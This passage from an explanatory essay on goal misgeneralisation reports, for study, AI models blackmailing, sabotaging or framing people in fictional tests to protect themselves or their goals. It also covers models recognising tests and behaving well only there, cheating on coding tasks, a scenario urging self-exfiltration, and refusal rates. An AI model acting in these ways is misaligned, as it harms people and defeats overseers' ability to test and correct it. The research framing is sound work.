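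They attribute this to the agent's input, which is three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, with none for yellow. A yellow object shows up in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find the yellow line using either one alone. On a black background, a yellow gem shows up in the green grid but a red line doesn't, so an agent that relies on that grid picks the gem and seems to be choosing by colour. A green line and a yellow gem both show up in the green grid, so the same agent may pick the line, as if it were choosing by shape.

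Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents in the same way except for the *random seed*, which sets the initial weights and the training mazes. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others the gem. On black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. These results only partly fit the explanation. An agent's choice between the red and green lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so something else also affected the latter choice.

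Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Engineers who thoroughly test one agent learn what that agent pursues, but another agent trained the same way could pursue something else.

### Ambiguous examples for language models

More than one rule can also fit the examples given to a language model. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues studied this in GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. They put 16 labelled examples in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. In one case, the examples labelled 1 were favourable film reviews and those labelled 0 were unfavourable restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. On new reviews where sentiment and topic implied different labels,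 such as praise for a restaurant, GPT-3 labelled by sentiment 92 per cent of the time.

A one-line instruction to classify by topic reversed this preference almost completely. Other preferences were harder to shift. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions kept classifying by sentiment even when the prompt told it to use punctuation and included examples where only punctuation gave the right label.

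The two versions of GPT-3 also had different biases on tasks that compare two pieces of text. The original model tended to rely on shallow clues, such as how many words the texts shared, while the instruction-trained version relied on their meaning. Instruction training may not fully explain this difference, because the versions also had different pretraining data. But earlier training clearly affected how each model interpreted the same ambiguous examples.

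To control that earlier training, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For the statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data came from a statement for which both rules give the same result.

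The models also had to copy statements word for word. Copying doesn't require either rule, yet the copied sentences largely determined which rule the models used for questions. If those sentences had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, models tended strongly to use the correct rule. If the clauses came only at the end, or if there was no copying task, models never got more than 75 per cent of the test questions right. All the models did perfectly on questions like those in training.

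When the data mixed both kinds of copied sentence, the outcome depended more on chance. Qin and colleagues used 50 random seeds for each data set. Some models settled on the correct rule and got every test question right, some settled on the simpler rule and got every one wrong, and many kept switching between the two until training ended.

Models that saw only a few sentence structures memorised them. Models that saw many committed to a general rule, but which rule depended on the kind of sentence that dominated. When 99 per cent of the copied sentences had no clause in the middle, adding variety to the other 1 per cent made models commit more reliably to the wrong rule.

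The conditions for persistent excitation concern what data can rule out. By this standard, the copied sentences contain no evidence about how to form questions, but they still changed what the model learned by making one way of representing sentences more useful than another. Designers who can't add distinguishing cases may therefore be able to influence what a model learns with other data, though they would need to know in advance which data have the right effect.

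### Learning several hypotheses and choosing between them

A learner can also keep several answers that fit the data and choose between them later. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents such a method for classifying images and text. One of its motivating examples is a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain to treat it. A network can score well on these images by detecting the drain, then fail on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

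The DivDis method trains one network with two or more *heads*, or separate outputs. Every head has to fit the labelled training data. The method also trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled examples from the setting where the network will be used. Requiring the heads to disagree would not be enough, because one head could reverse the other's answers while relying on the same feature. A person then labels the few examples on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

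Ideally, one head would predict reward from the coin and the other from the right-hand end of the level. The two heads would then disagree on unlabelled levels with the coin in other places, and a single label could be enough to choose between them. In experiments where a misleading feature matched the label in every training example, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that retrained the network on 128 labels.

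With DivDis, nobody has to think of the proxy beforehand, as they would when designing distinguishing cases by hand. But the unlabelled data must already contain such cases, and one of the heads must have learned the intended rule. In the linear version of CoinRun, infinitely many weight pairs fit the data at q = 0, and two heads can represent only two of them. DivDis produces predictors rather than agents, so to use it for an agent, engineers would have to train a reward model this way or train several agents and compare them.

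### What alignment training adds to pretraining

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before a company trains it to behave well. This later training covers a small fraction of the situations the model will meet. If the model behaves well in the others, the later training data may have ruled out worse objectives, or pretraining may have made good behaviour the easiest way to fit those data.

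*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on which objective a learner adopts when the data leave it open. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests that gave an AI agent the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to protect itself or its goal. Researchers at Anthropic trained copies of the model on different data and measured how often each copy misbehaved.

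| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, so these conversations look much less like the tests. Training on them nevertheless matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misalignment in separate assessments of this kind.

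The data set in the second row is ambiguous, because "decline in situations like this one" fits the transcripts as well as "act ethically" does. Explanations may narrow the choice, because the model also has to produce the reasons, which apply in many other situations. The content of the answers mattered too. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

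They suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from AI characters, including those in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This makes sense if the safety data leave open whether the lesson is "Claude behaves well" or "AI systems behave well". Conversations that feature only Claude are consistent with both, just as levels with the coin at the right-hand end are consistent with seeking either the coin or the wall beside it.

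The researchers then tried to change those expectations directly. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Neither targeted the kinds of situation in the tests, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a further experiment, they gave the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness to several versions of a smaller model, some of which had first been trained on the documents. Those versions kept their advantage. If the reinforcement learning data alone had determined the outcome, the versions should have become more alike during training. The starting point therefore mattered, at least for a training run of that length.

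Good scores on such tests may also mean that the model recognised it was being tested. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads a team that studies the inner workings of models, describes Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on misalignment tests because it had realised they were tests. "Behave well when this looks like a test" is another objective that fits the training data. The advice conversations give a model less opportunity to learn it because they don't resemble the tests, but the audits that showed better results from them are also tests, which a model could recognise.

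### Training for honesty in one field and testing it in others

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) reports a larger experiment. The researchers wrote conversations in twelve fields, including law, education and health, that call for traits such as truthfulness or openness to correction. These conversations made up 5 per cent of one model's reinforcement learning data, and the reward depended on whether the model showed the trait the conversation called for. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual data only.

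The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Unlike Anthropic's researchers, Jagadeesh and colleagues did not train the model on special documents first.

They also trained a model with the extra 5 per cent made up only of conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. In one of these, which uses coding tasks that the model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

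Rewards from conversations about health can't determine how a model behaves when it writes code, because a model that was honest with patients and cheated at programming would earn the same rewards in those conversations. The improvement in coding must therefore depend on how the model already connected the two kinds of behaviour, and most of that connection probably comes from pretraining. Such connections can also do harm, as earlier studies found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in many unrelated ways.

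Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that aligned behaviour may be "relatively low-dimensional", meaning that a few underlying traits account for much of it. If so, a small amount of data could be enough, because it would need to vary in only a few ways. Their evidence is modest. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.11. The strongest common factor explained 28 per cent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. Some shared trait seems to exist, but it does not explain most of the differences between models.

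The study checked several other explanations for the improvement:

- **The topics of the conversations.** A model trained on the same conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness, showed no significant improvement. The reward made the difference.
- **More refusals.** The model trained on the traits refused 24 per cent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13 per cent for the comparison model. When the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.
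- **Recognising tests.** Sixteen evaluations used material from real conversations with users, and the model did better on 14 of them. The average gain there was 3.6 points, well below the 9 points for the whole set.

The gain was smaller on real conversations, perhaps because the model behaves somewhat better when it recognises a test, though those evaluations may differ in other ways too. A model that acted on its beliefs about what graders reward could also do well on many of the 53.

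The researchers also tried to make the trained model behave badly. A prompt that told it to play a bad medical adviser lowered its average score on five health evaluations from 0.46 to 0.34, while the comparison model fell from 0.40 to 0.14. The trained model also degraded less when they trained it further on harmful medical advice. However, the comparison model in that test had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

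Both companies' results fit the view that alignment training mostly strengthens tendencies a pretrained model already has. That can work very well, and it explains how so little data can have such broad effects. It also means the same data might have a different effect on a model with different pretraining. Neither study shows that its data would give such a model the same values.

### Adding high-stakes decisions to the training data

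Designers who don't want to depend on a favourable bias can try to cover more of the situations that matter in the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for this with an analogy from computer vision. A network that has learned to recognise forks with three and five prongs will probably recognise one with four, but it may well fail on a wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table. The essay likens this second case to training a model as a chatbot and hoping that it will also behave well when it has the chance to run the world.

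The essay therefore proposes training on the decisions that worry people most. In one scenario, a user argues persuasively that the model should help copy itself out of its developer's control. In another, the model realises it could steer the people around it towards a world that almost everyone would prefer. The designers would also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the setting and the length of the conversation. Even a small share of such examples would provide a direct training signal about these choices. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for varying irrelevant details. When they added descriptions of tools the model never needed, along with more varied instructions, its scores on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster during reinforcement learning.

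The essay itself raises the main objection, which is that this training could amount to lying to a system that can work out the truth. For example, most of a model's training might reward it for seeking power, while a final stage teaches it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A model that reasons well might notice the conflict and decide that it had been wrong about its own goals.

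How serious this is depends on the rest of the training data. If the other data fit both goals equally well, the new examples decide between them without contradicting anything, as a few levels with the coin moved would. If the other data favour a different goal, a capable model can learn the new examples as exceptions. It might give the approved answer whenever someone asks about its goals and otherwise behave as before. The essay points out that developers already train for several objectives at once, including following instructions and keeping users engaged, and that nobody has a good account of what it would mean for such a system to have a "true goal".

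One reader of the essay said that Anthropic had apparently tried something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at detecting when it was being tested. The essay's author agreed that this was bad news and suggested using more varied scenarios, but wasn't sure how much they would help.

Another reader asked how anyone could know which dimensions of the training data to broaden. Forks differ in their prongs, material and lighting, but text has no such obvious list of dimensions, and the space is so large that covering even slightly more of it might take vastly more data. The author replied that nobody knows. A model may represent honesty in general separately from honesty when someone can check, and training on conversations that someone checks might strengthen only the second.

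## When the learner's own behaviour produces the data

An agent trained by reinforcement learning produces part of its own training data, because its actions determine which situations it encounters and which rewards it receives. An agent that always runs to the right therefore gathers very little evidence about anything else.

Control engineers have the same problem when they try to identify a machine while a controller is running it. They call this *closed-loop identification*, because the machine's output feeds back into its input. They often have no alternative. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) note in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* that safety or production needs may prevent engineers from switching off the controller, and that economic and biological systems may have feedback built in.

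### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a machine's state x changes according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise,

where u is the control signal, and an engineer wants to find a and b. If the controller always sets u = −k·x, the equation becomes

x(t+1) = (a − b·k)·x(t) + noise.

The data now determine only a − b·k. If the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, with k = 0.4, each state is on average 0.8 times the one before. A machine with a = 1 and b = 0.5 would behave the same way, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 is also 0.8. A longer record would allow a more precise estimate of the 0.8 but couldn't distinguish the two machines. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing k doesn't help either. The control signal is always −0.4 times the state, just as the feature for the right-hand end always equals the feature for the coin in the original CoinRun levels, although here the controller creates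 the correlation.

The engineer can tell the two machines apart by changing the gain k, as the approaching deadline did in the tasks that Yu and Ni studied. With k = 0.6, the true machine's state shrinks to 0.6 times its previous value, while the other machine's shrinks to 0.7 times.

Adding a random test signal v to the control also works. The next state is then 0.8·x + b·v + noise. Because v is unrelated to x, the machine's response to v reveals b. If v has a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, 10,000 steps are enough to estimate b to within about 0.1.

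Feedback can sometimes make an experiment more informative. Gustavsson and colleagues looked for the most informative experiment on a simple system whose output could vary only by a limited amount. The best one used a controller to suppress as much of the noise as possible, then added a test signal until the output varied as much as allowed. Except in a special case, no experiment without feedback was as informative, because the noise used up part of the permitted variation.

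### Estimates that confirm themselves

An adaptive controller chooses its gain from its current estimates. The simplest approach is *certainty equivalence*, which means fitting a model to the data and then acting as if the model were exact. Suppose the controller minimises the expected value of x(t+1)² + u(t)² at each step. The best gain is then

k = ab/(b² + 1),

which is 0.6 for the true machine. If the controller's estimates are a = 1 and b = 0.5, however, it computes a gain of 0.4. With that gain its model predicts that the state will shrink to 0.8 times its previous value, and this is what happens. The estimates are wrong, but the data they lead to agree with them, so the controller has no reason to change them. If the noise has a variance of 1, the average cost per step is about 3.2, compared with 2.1 at the gain of 0.6.

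An estimate of b = 0 is even worse. The controller then never acts, because acting would have no effect according to its model, so it never collects evidence about b. It would stay inactive even while the state grew by 20 per cent at every step. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (Bartos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of trap as a well-known failure of controllers that act greedily on their estimates.

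Some wrong estimates still give the best controller. If control effort is not penalized and the only goal is to bring the next state as close to zero as possible, the best gain is a/b. A controller that computes this gain from its own estimates always predicts an average next state of zero, and the data match that prediction only if the gain is correct. For example, the estimates a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 are wrong, but they give the correct gain of 1.2. When control effort is penalized, this usually stops being true. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) credits Polderman with a geometric argument from 1986 that finding the best controller then requires the true parameters.

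### Why excitation fades as control improves

Early in learning, an adaptive controller often provides its own excitation, because its gain changes as its estimates change, and the data then cover several gains. Once the estimates settle, the gain stops changing and this source of information disappears, whether or not the estimates are right. Control is also usually meant to reduce variation in the machine's output, and Gustavsson and colleagues note that doing this well leaves less information in the data.

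Borghesi and colleagues proved that if the state of a stable, controllable linear system with one input is not persistently exciting, the input must stay close to some fixed multiple of the state for arbitrarily long stretches.

Continued adaptation can make matters worse. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* describes *bursting*, which can occur when a system has disturbances but too little excitation. The disturbances push the estimates in directions the data don't constrain, with no visible effect at first. Eventually the gain becomes so poor that the machine's output swings wildly. These swings provide new excitation, the estimates recover, and the cycle can begin again.

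### How much information is worth paying for

In 1960 Feldbaum introduced the term *dual control* for the problem of choosing actions that both control a system now and provide information for controlling it later. Finding the best dual controller is intractable in general, but some special cases have explicit solutions.

A machine with a = 1.2 is hard to control when b may be either 1 or −1, because nobody knows which way a push will move it. No fixed gain k is safe, because the state is multiplied by 1.2 − k in one case and 1.2 + k in the other, and at least one of these is 1.2 or more in size. A single push would show which case applies. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives a controller for a broader version of this problem, in which the machine has one input and engineers know how it behaves without control. The controller randomises its action when it has too little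 data, and otherwise acts on its estimates. In a simulation, it did nothing for three steps because exploring wasn't yet worthwhile, then randomised its control for one step and quickly learned the unknown parameters.

For linear systems with quadratic costs, we can calculate roughly how much exploration is worth its price. Performance is measured by *regret*, the extra cost over T steps compared with a controller that knew the system from the start. Suppose the controller adds random noise with variance s² to its actions. The noise costs about s² per step, or T·s² in total. It also makes the estimates more accurate, with errors of about 1/(s√T). Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that once the estimates are good enough, the cost of acting on them grows with the square of their error. That comes to about 1/(s²T) per step,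 or 1/s² in total. Leaving out constants, the regret is

T·s² + 1/s²,

which is smallest when s² = 1/√T. For 10,000 steps the best variance is 0.01 and the regret is 200. With ten times more noise, or ten times less, it is about 1,000. For a million steps the best variance falls to 0.001 and the regret is 2,000, so the price per step is a tenth of what it was. Exploration should therefore become weaker over time but never stop completely.

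Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that no method can in general keep regret growing more slowly than √T. For almost any system and any method, there is a nearby system on which the method's regret grows at least this fast. The proof uses systems like the two machines above, which behave identically under the best controller for one of them. A method can tell them apart only by departing from that controller, which adds to its regret.

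*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) shows when regret can grow more slowly than √T. The learner starts near a known model, and the remaining uncertainty is smaller for longer tasks. Regret grows with √T if some change to the system would require a different controller but cannot be detected while the current best controller is in use. If every undetectable change leaves the best controller the same, regret grows at most with the logarithm of T. In the one-state example with a and b both unknown, the slower growth applies when a = 0, because the best gain is then zero whatever b is and the learner doesn't need to learn b. For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14.

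### Cases that are available but never visited

Suppose designers put the coin on a high ledge in 10 per cent of CoinRun levels, and the agent has already learned to run right. The ledge levels are distinguishing cases, because running right misses the coin. But if the agent climbs to the ledge in only one of every 1,000 attempts at these levels, it gets the coin from a ledge in only one of every 10,000 attempts overall. Its other attempts at these levels earn nothing, so their rewards don't favour any action over another. An agent that never climbed would get no training signal from these levels.

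The share of distinguishing levels therefore overstates the evidence the agent receives. This may partly explain why 15,000 distinguishing levels were not enough in one of the cheese mazes, since a mouse that heads straight for the corner will often miss cheese elsewhere.

### Successes that training has to see

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, November 2026) measures how often a model must try a better action before reinforcement learning picks it up. In its text puzzles, obstacles block the way out of a room, and each obstacle has two possible tools, such as a key and a hammer for a locked chest. Normally the key works 80 per cent of the time and the hammer never does. In 5 per cent of cases the lock has changed, and only the hammer works.

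A failed attempt with the key could be due to bad luck or a changed lock. The probability that the lock has changed is 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. If the agent has only one attempt left, it should switch to the hammer once this probability passes about 44 per cent. The best policy is therefore to try the key twice and then switch.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by scripted players, which let them control how often the models saw a player switch in time. They then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same problem several times and learns to favour the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from that group.

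When the games regularly included timely switching, reinforcement learning improved the models' decisions after both one and two failures. The probability of choosing the hammer rose from 56 to 77 per cent after two failures and fell from 22 to 10 per cent after one, when switching is still premature.

The researchers then made timely switching rarer in the games. When it occurred in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 training runs with groups of 4 attempts learned to switch. When it occurred in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training even lowered the small probability these models gave the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked.

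In most runs, the model learned to switch for all nine tested tools or for none. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general rule from its successes elsewhere.

The best predictor of a run's outcome was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched in time and won. The researchers could calculate this number from the model before reinforcement learning began. A run with about 10 such groups expected had a 10% chance of learning to switch. The chance rose to 50% with 35 groups and 90% with 80.

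To see why groups matter more than attempts, suppose an attempt at a changed lock has a 1 per cent chance of switching in time and winning. The standard budget was 102,400 attempts, which at this rate would include about 51 such wins however the researchers divided them into groups. The study's fitted formula gives these predictions:

| Attempts per group | Groups with a changed lock | Groups with a win | Chance of learning to switch |
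|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 50 | 69% |
| 64 | 80 | 38 | 53% |
| 256 | 20 | 18 | 23% |

In large groups, several wins often fall in the same group, where the extra ones add little.

More training helped with rare actions. When timely switching appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times as much training, almost exactly as the formula predicted. If switching were ten times rarer, a 50% chance of success would take about 40 times the original amount of training. Repeating problems also helped. With groups of 256 attempts, only 1 of 10 runs succeeded after training on 400 problems once each, but all 10 succeeded after training on the same problems eight times each.

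The count predicted success better than the number of attempts or problems did across changes in learning rate, optimiser and model size, but the number of groups needed varied, so the figure of 35 applies only to this world and training recipe. All the obstacles had the same structure, which may explain why runs learned everything or nothing. The researchers could not repeat the experiment with OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, because it could not yet play whole games reliably enough. The study concerns which action a model learns rather than which objective it adopts. But "keep using the key" resembles a proxy because it usually earns the reward, and training strengthened it when successful exceptions were too rare.

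### Adding excitation on purpose

Designers can start some episodes in states that the agent would seldom reach by itself. An agent that starts on the ledge beside the coin will often pick it up by chance, whatever it has learned about running right. Varied starting states also helped identify costs in the linear tasks that Zhang and Ringh studied. But a few starts on the ledge may teach the agent only to take a coin within reach, so it also needs starts further away to learn to climb from the ground.

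Demonstrations can make a rare action common enough for reinforcement learning to find it. In the puzzle study, the initial training games did this when they showed timely switching often enough. The variety of demonstrations also matters. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, trained copies of a language model on equal numbers of correct solutions, chosen to be either varied or similar. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions solved 1,133 test questions that the other missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. The comparison used a single run of each.

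They suggest that varied demonstrations produce more groups with both successes and failures. Average accuracy doesn't show this. A model that always solves half its problems and never solves the rest has the same accuracy as one that solves every problem half the time. But the first gets no signal from any group, while more than 99 per cent of the second's groups of eight attempts contain both outcomes. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7 per cent of 64 maths problems, compared with 46.9 per cent for the other model. The difference is only five problems, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

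Designers can also reward the agent for exploring. In linear control, Bartos and colleagues reduce the penalty on states and actions in directions where data are scarce, so the controller explores where its estimates are most uncertain. Adding plain noise would also disturb directions in which ordinary operation already provides enough information. The bonus shrinks as data accumulate. If a bonus for reaching new situations stayed large throughout training, the agent could learn to seek novelty as a proxy for the intended objective. Such a bonus also rewards reaching new situations even where the intended objective and the existing proxy agree.

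The comparison with a control engineer's test signal is loose. In a linear system, even a small push changes the next state, so random noise works as a test signal. In reinforcement learning, the reward may depend on a long sequence of correct actions. Simchowitz and Foster note that the number of attempts random exploration needs can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. If reaching the coin takes 20 correct two-way choices in a row, choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

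An engineer also sets the strength of a test signal, but an agent's exploration usually comes from the randomness of its policy. Training can reduce that randomness before the agent finds the better action, as it did in the puzzle runs where the agent never learned to switch. An engineer learns as much about b from a failed push as from a successful one, but an agent trained only on success or failure learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, however different they were.

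## Choosing training situations to separate objectives

Designers can often choose which situations go into training, and some situations separate objectives far more efficiently than others. Statisticians and engineers call the study of such choices *experiment design*. Designers can use its methods to score and compare several plans in advance, then run only one.

### Three ways to score an experiment

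Most of these scores start from the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on the unknown parameters. If a small change in some combination of parameters would make the data much less likely, the data contain a lot of information about that combination. When the output is a weighted sum of known features plus independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the matrix is

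F = (φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φ_Nφ_Nᵀ)/σ².

For a linear model, the information matrix is the second-moment matrix of the features multiplied by N/σ², where N is the number of observations and σ² is the noise variance. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that this matrix doesn't depend on the true parameters, and that its inverse is the covariance matrix of the least-squares estimate, whose diagonal entries are the variances of the estimated weights.

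To rank experiments, we have to reduce the matrix to a single number. *Input Design for System Identification via Convex Relaxation* (2010) lists three common ways to do this. The last column of the table applies them to the two-feature version of CoinRun, leaving out N and σ². As before, q is the share of episodes in which the coin and the right-hand end disagree.

| Criterion | Calculation | What it makes as small as possible | Two-feature example |
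|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | Maximise the determinant of F | The volume of the region of plausible weights | Maximise 4q(1 − q) |
| A-optimal | Minimise the trace of F⁻¹ | The average variance of the weights | Minimise 1/(2q(1 − q)) |
| E-optimal | Maximise the smallest eigenvalue of F | The variance in the least certain direction | Maximise the smaller of 2q and 2(1 − q) |

If every episode requires the same resources, q = ½ is optimal under all three criteria. The E-criterion is the same quantity as the excitation level. The A-criterion measures average variance, which is about 13 times as large at q = 0.02 as at q = ½, so the designers would need about 13 times as many episodes for the same average precision.

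### When distinguishing cases cost more

A distinguishing case may cost more than an ordinary one, perhaps because a person has to invent it or check its reward. Suppose an ordinary episode costs 1 unit, a distinguishing one costs c, and the budget is B. With n₁ ordinary episodes and n₂ distinguishing ones, the variance of w1 + w2 is σ²/n₁ and the variance of w1 − w2 is σ²/n₂. Each weight has a variance equal to a quarter of their sum, so the A-optimal design minimises

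1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ + c·n₂ = B.

One more unit spent on ordinary episodes buys one episode and reduces the first term by about 1/n₁². The same unit spent on distinguishing episodes buys only 1/c of an episode, and reduces the second term by about 1/(c·n₂²). At the best split these two gains are equal, which gives n₁ = √c·n₂. The share of distinguishing cases is then

q = n₂/(n₁ + n₂) = 1/(1 + √c).

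At c = 100 this is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The three criteria no longer give the same design. The D-optimal design maximises n₁·n₂ by spending half the budget on each kind of episode. The E-optimal design uses equal numbers of both kinds, however expensive the distinguishing episodes are. The table compares all three for c = 100, a budget of 10,000 and σ = 1.

| Criterion | Ordinary episodes | Distinguishing episodes | Share distinguishing | Standard deviation of w1 + w2 | Standard deviation of w1 − w2 |
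|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| A-optimal | 909 | 91 | 9% | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| E-optimal | 99 | 99 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The D-optimal design is the least precise about w1 − w2, the quantity that separates the coin from the right-hand end. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on how we write the parameters. Suppose we use the sum and the difference of the weights as the parameters, and record the difference in tenths, so that a difference of 1 becomes 10. The A-optimal share then rises from 9 to 50 per cent, although the game hasn't changed, while the D-optimal share stays at 1 per cent.

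The 9 per cent figure is close to the share that ordinary training needed in two of the maze games, but this is a coincidence. The formula is about how precisely weights are estimated from noisy rewards. It doesn't account for the order in which a network learns things or how easily it can detect the proxy.

### Paying for precision only where it matters

*Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes the aim of experiment design as getting the minimum information that the modelling goals require, at the lowest cost. In *least-costly* design, the engineer minimises the cost of reaching a fixed precision, instead of maximising the precision for a fixed cost. In *application-oriented* design, the engineer also works out the required precision from what the model is for.

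The savings can be large. Suppose again that a distinguishing episode costs 100 and that σ = 1, and that the designers need a standard deviation of 0.2 in whichever quantity matters. That takes 25 episodes of the relevant kind. If the coin will always be at the right-hand end after deployment, only w1 + w2 affects the scores, so 25 ordinary episodes are enough, at a total cost of 25. If the agent will have to choose between the coin and the right-hand end, w1 − w2 matters, and the 25 distinguishing episodes cost 2,500. Designers who don't know which of these will happen need both kinds of episode.

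The training situations a designer needs also depend on which candidate objectives are being considered. *Nonlinear System Identification* gives the example of a simple system that responds gradually to its input. The best input is a single sine wave if the engineer knows the form of the response and lacks only its time constant, but white noise if the engineer wants to estimate the response at every delay separately. Similarly, one kind of training level may be enough to tell whether the learned objective is the coin or the right-hand end, but a designer who also allows for objectives involving walls, enemies and colours needs levels that vary in all those ways.

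### The best experiment depends on the answer

The sine wave in that example should have an angular frequency of 1/τ, but τ is what the engineer is trying to find. *Adaptive experiment design for LTI systems* (2013) calls this kind of circularity a key problem in the field. The two-feature example avoids it only because its reward is linear in the weights.

A rough guess at τ is often good enough. For an input of fixed power, a sine wave chosen for half or twice the true τ still provides 64 per cent of the information that the best one would. If the guess is wrong by a factor of ten, the figure drops to 4 per cent. Engineers therefore often run a first experiment to estimate τ and use the estimate to design the next one. *Adaptive experiment design for LTI systems* describes a program that does this continuously, updating its model as data arrive and reshaping the input as if the latest model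 were true.

*Robust* design instead uses one input that works tolerably well for every plausible value. Suppose τ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 seconds. A single sine wave at 1 radian per second gives only 4 per cent of the best possible information at either extreme. Splitting the same power equally between waves at 0.25 and 4 radians per second gives at least 22 per cent across the whole range. With a robust design, the engineer accepts somewhat less precision at the most likely value to avoid learning almost nothing at another.

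Choosing each input based on the results so far can also shorten an experiment. *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025) gives a procedure that does this for linear systems with exact measurements. If the system is controllable and has n states and m inputs, the procedure identifies it in n + m steps. With seven states and three inputs, it takes ten steps, while an input sequence fixed in advance to satisfy Willems' lemma would need at least 31.

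Much less is known about systems that learn. *D-Optimal Input Design for Nonlinear FIR-type Systems* (2017) explains that for nonlinear systems, the information depends on more than the variances and correlations of the input, and that engineers had found optimal inputs only for restricted classes of systems and signals. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) reports that input design has received little attention in identification with neural networks, even though these networks often need huge amounts of data.

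### Choosing environments to reveal a reward function

An observer inferring a reward from an agent's choices learns the most when the agent chooses between two options it values almost equally. But to find such a pair, the observer must already know something about those values. Amin and Singh solve this circularity by narrowing the values down step by step.

They first consider an experimenter with complete control over where each action leads. The agent receives a reward for each state it arrives in, and always acts optimally. The experimenter sees what it would do in every state. The procedure has two stages:

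1. **Find the best and worst states.** The experimenter divides the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or swap to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second series of rounds finds the worst.
2. **Place every other state between them.** In each remaining state, the agent can stay there for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it gambles, the state is worth no more than the gamble. The experimenter then adjusts α and tries again, which halves the range of possible values each time.

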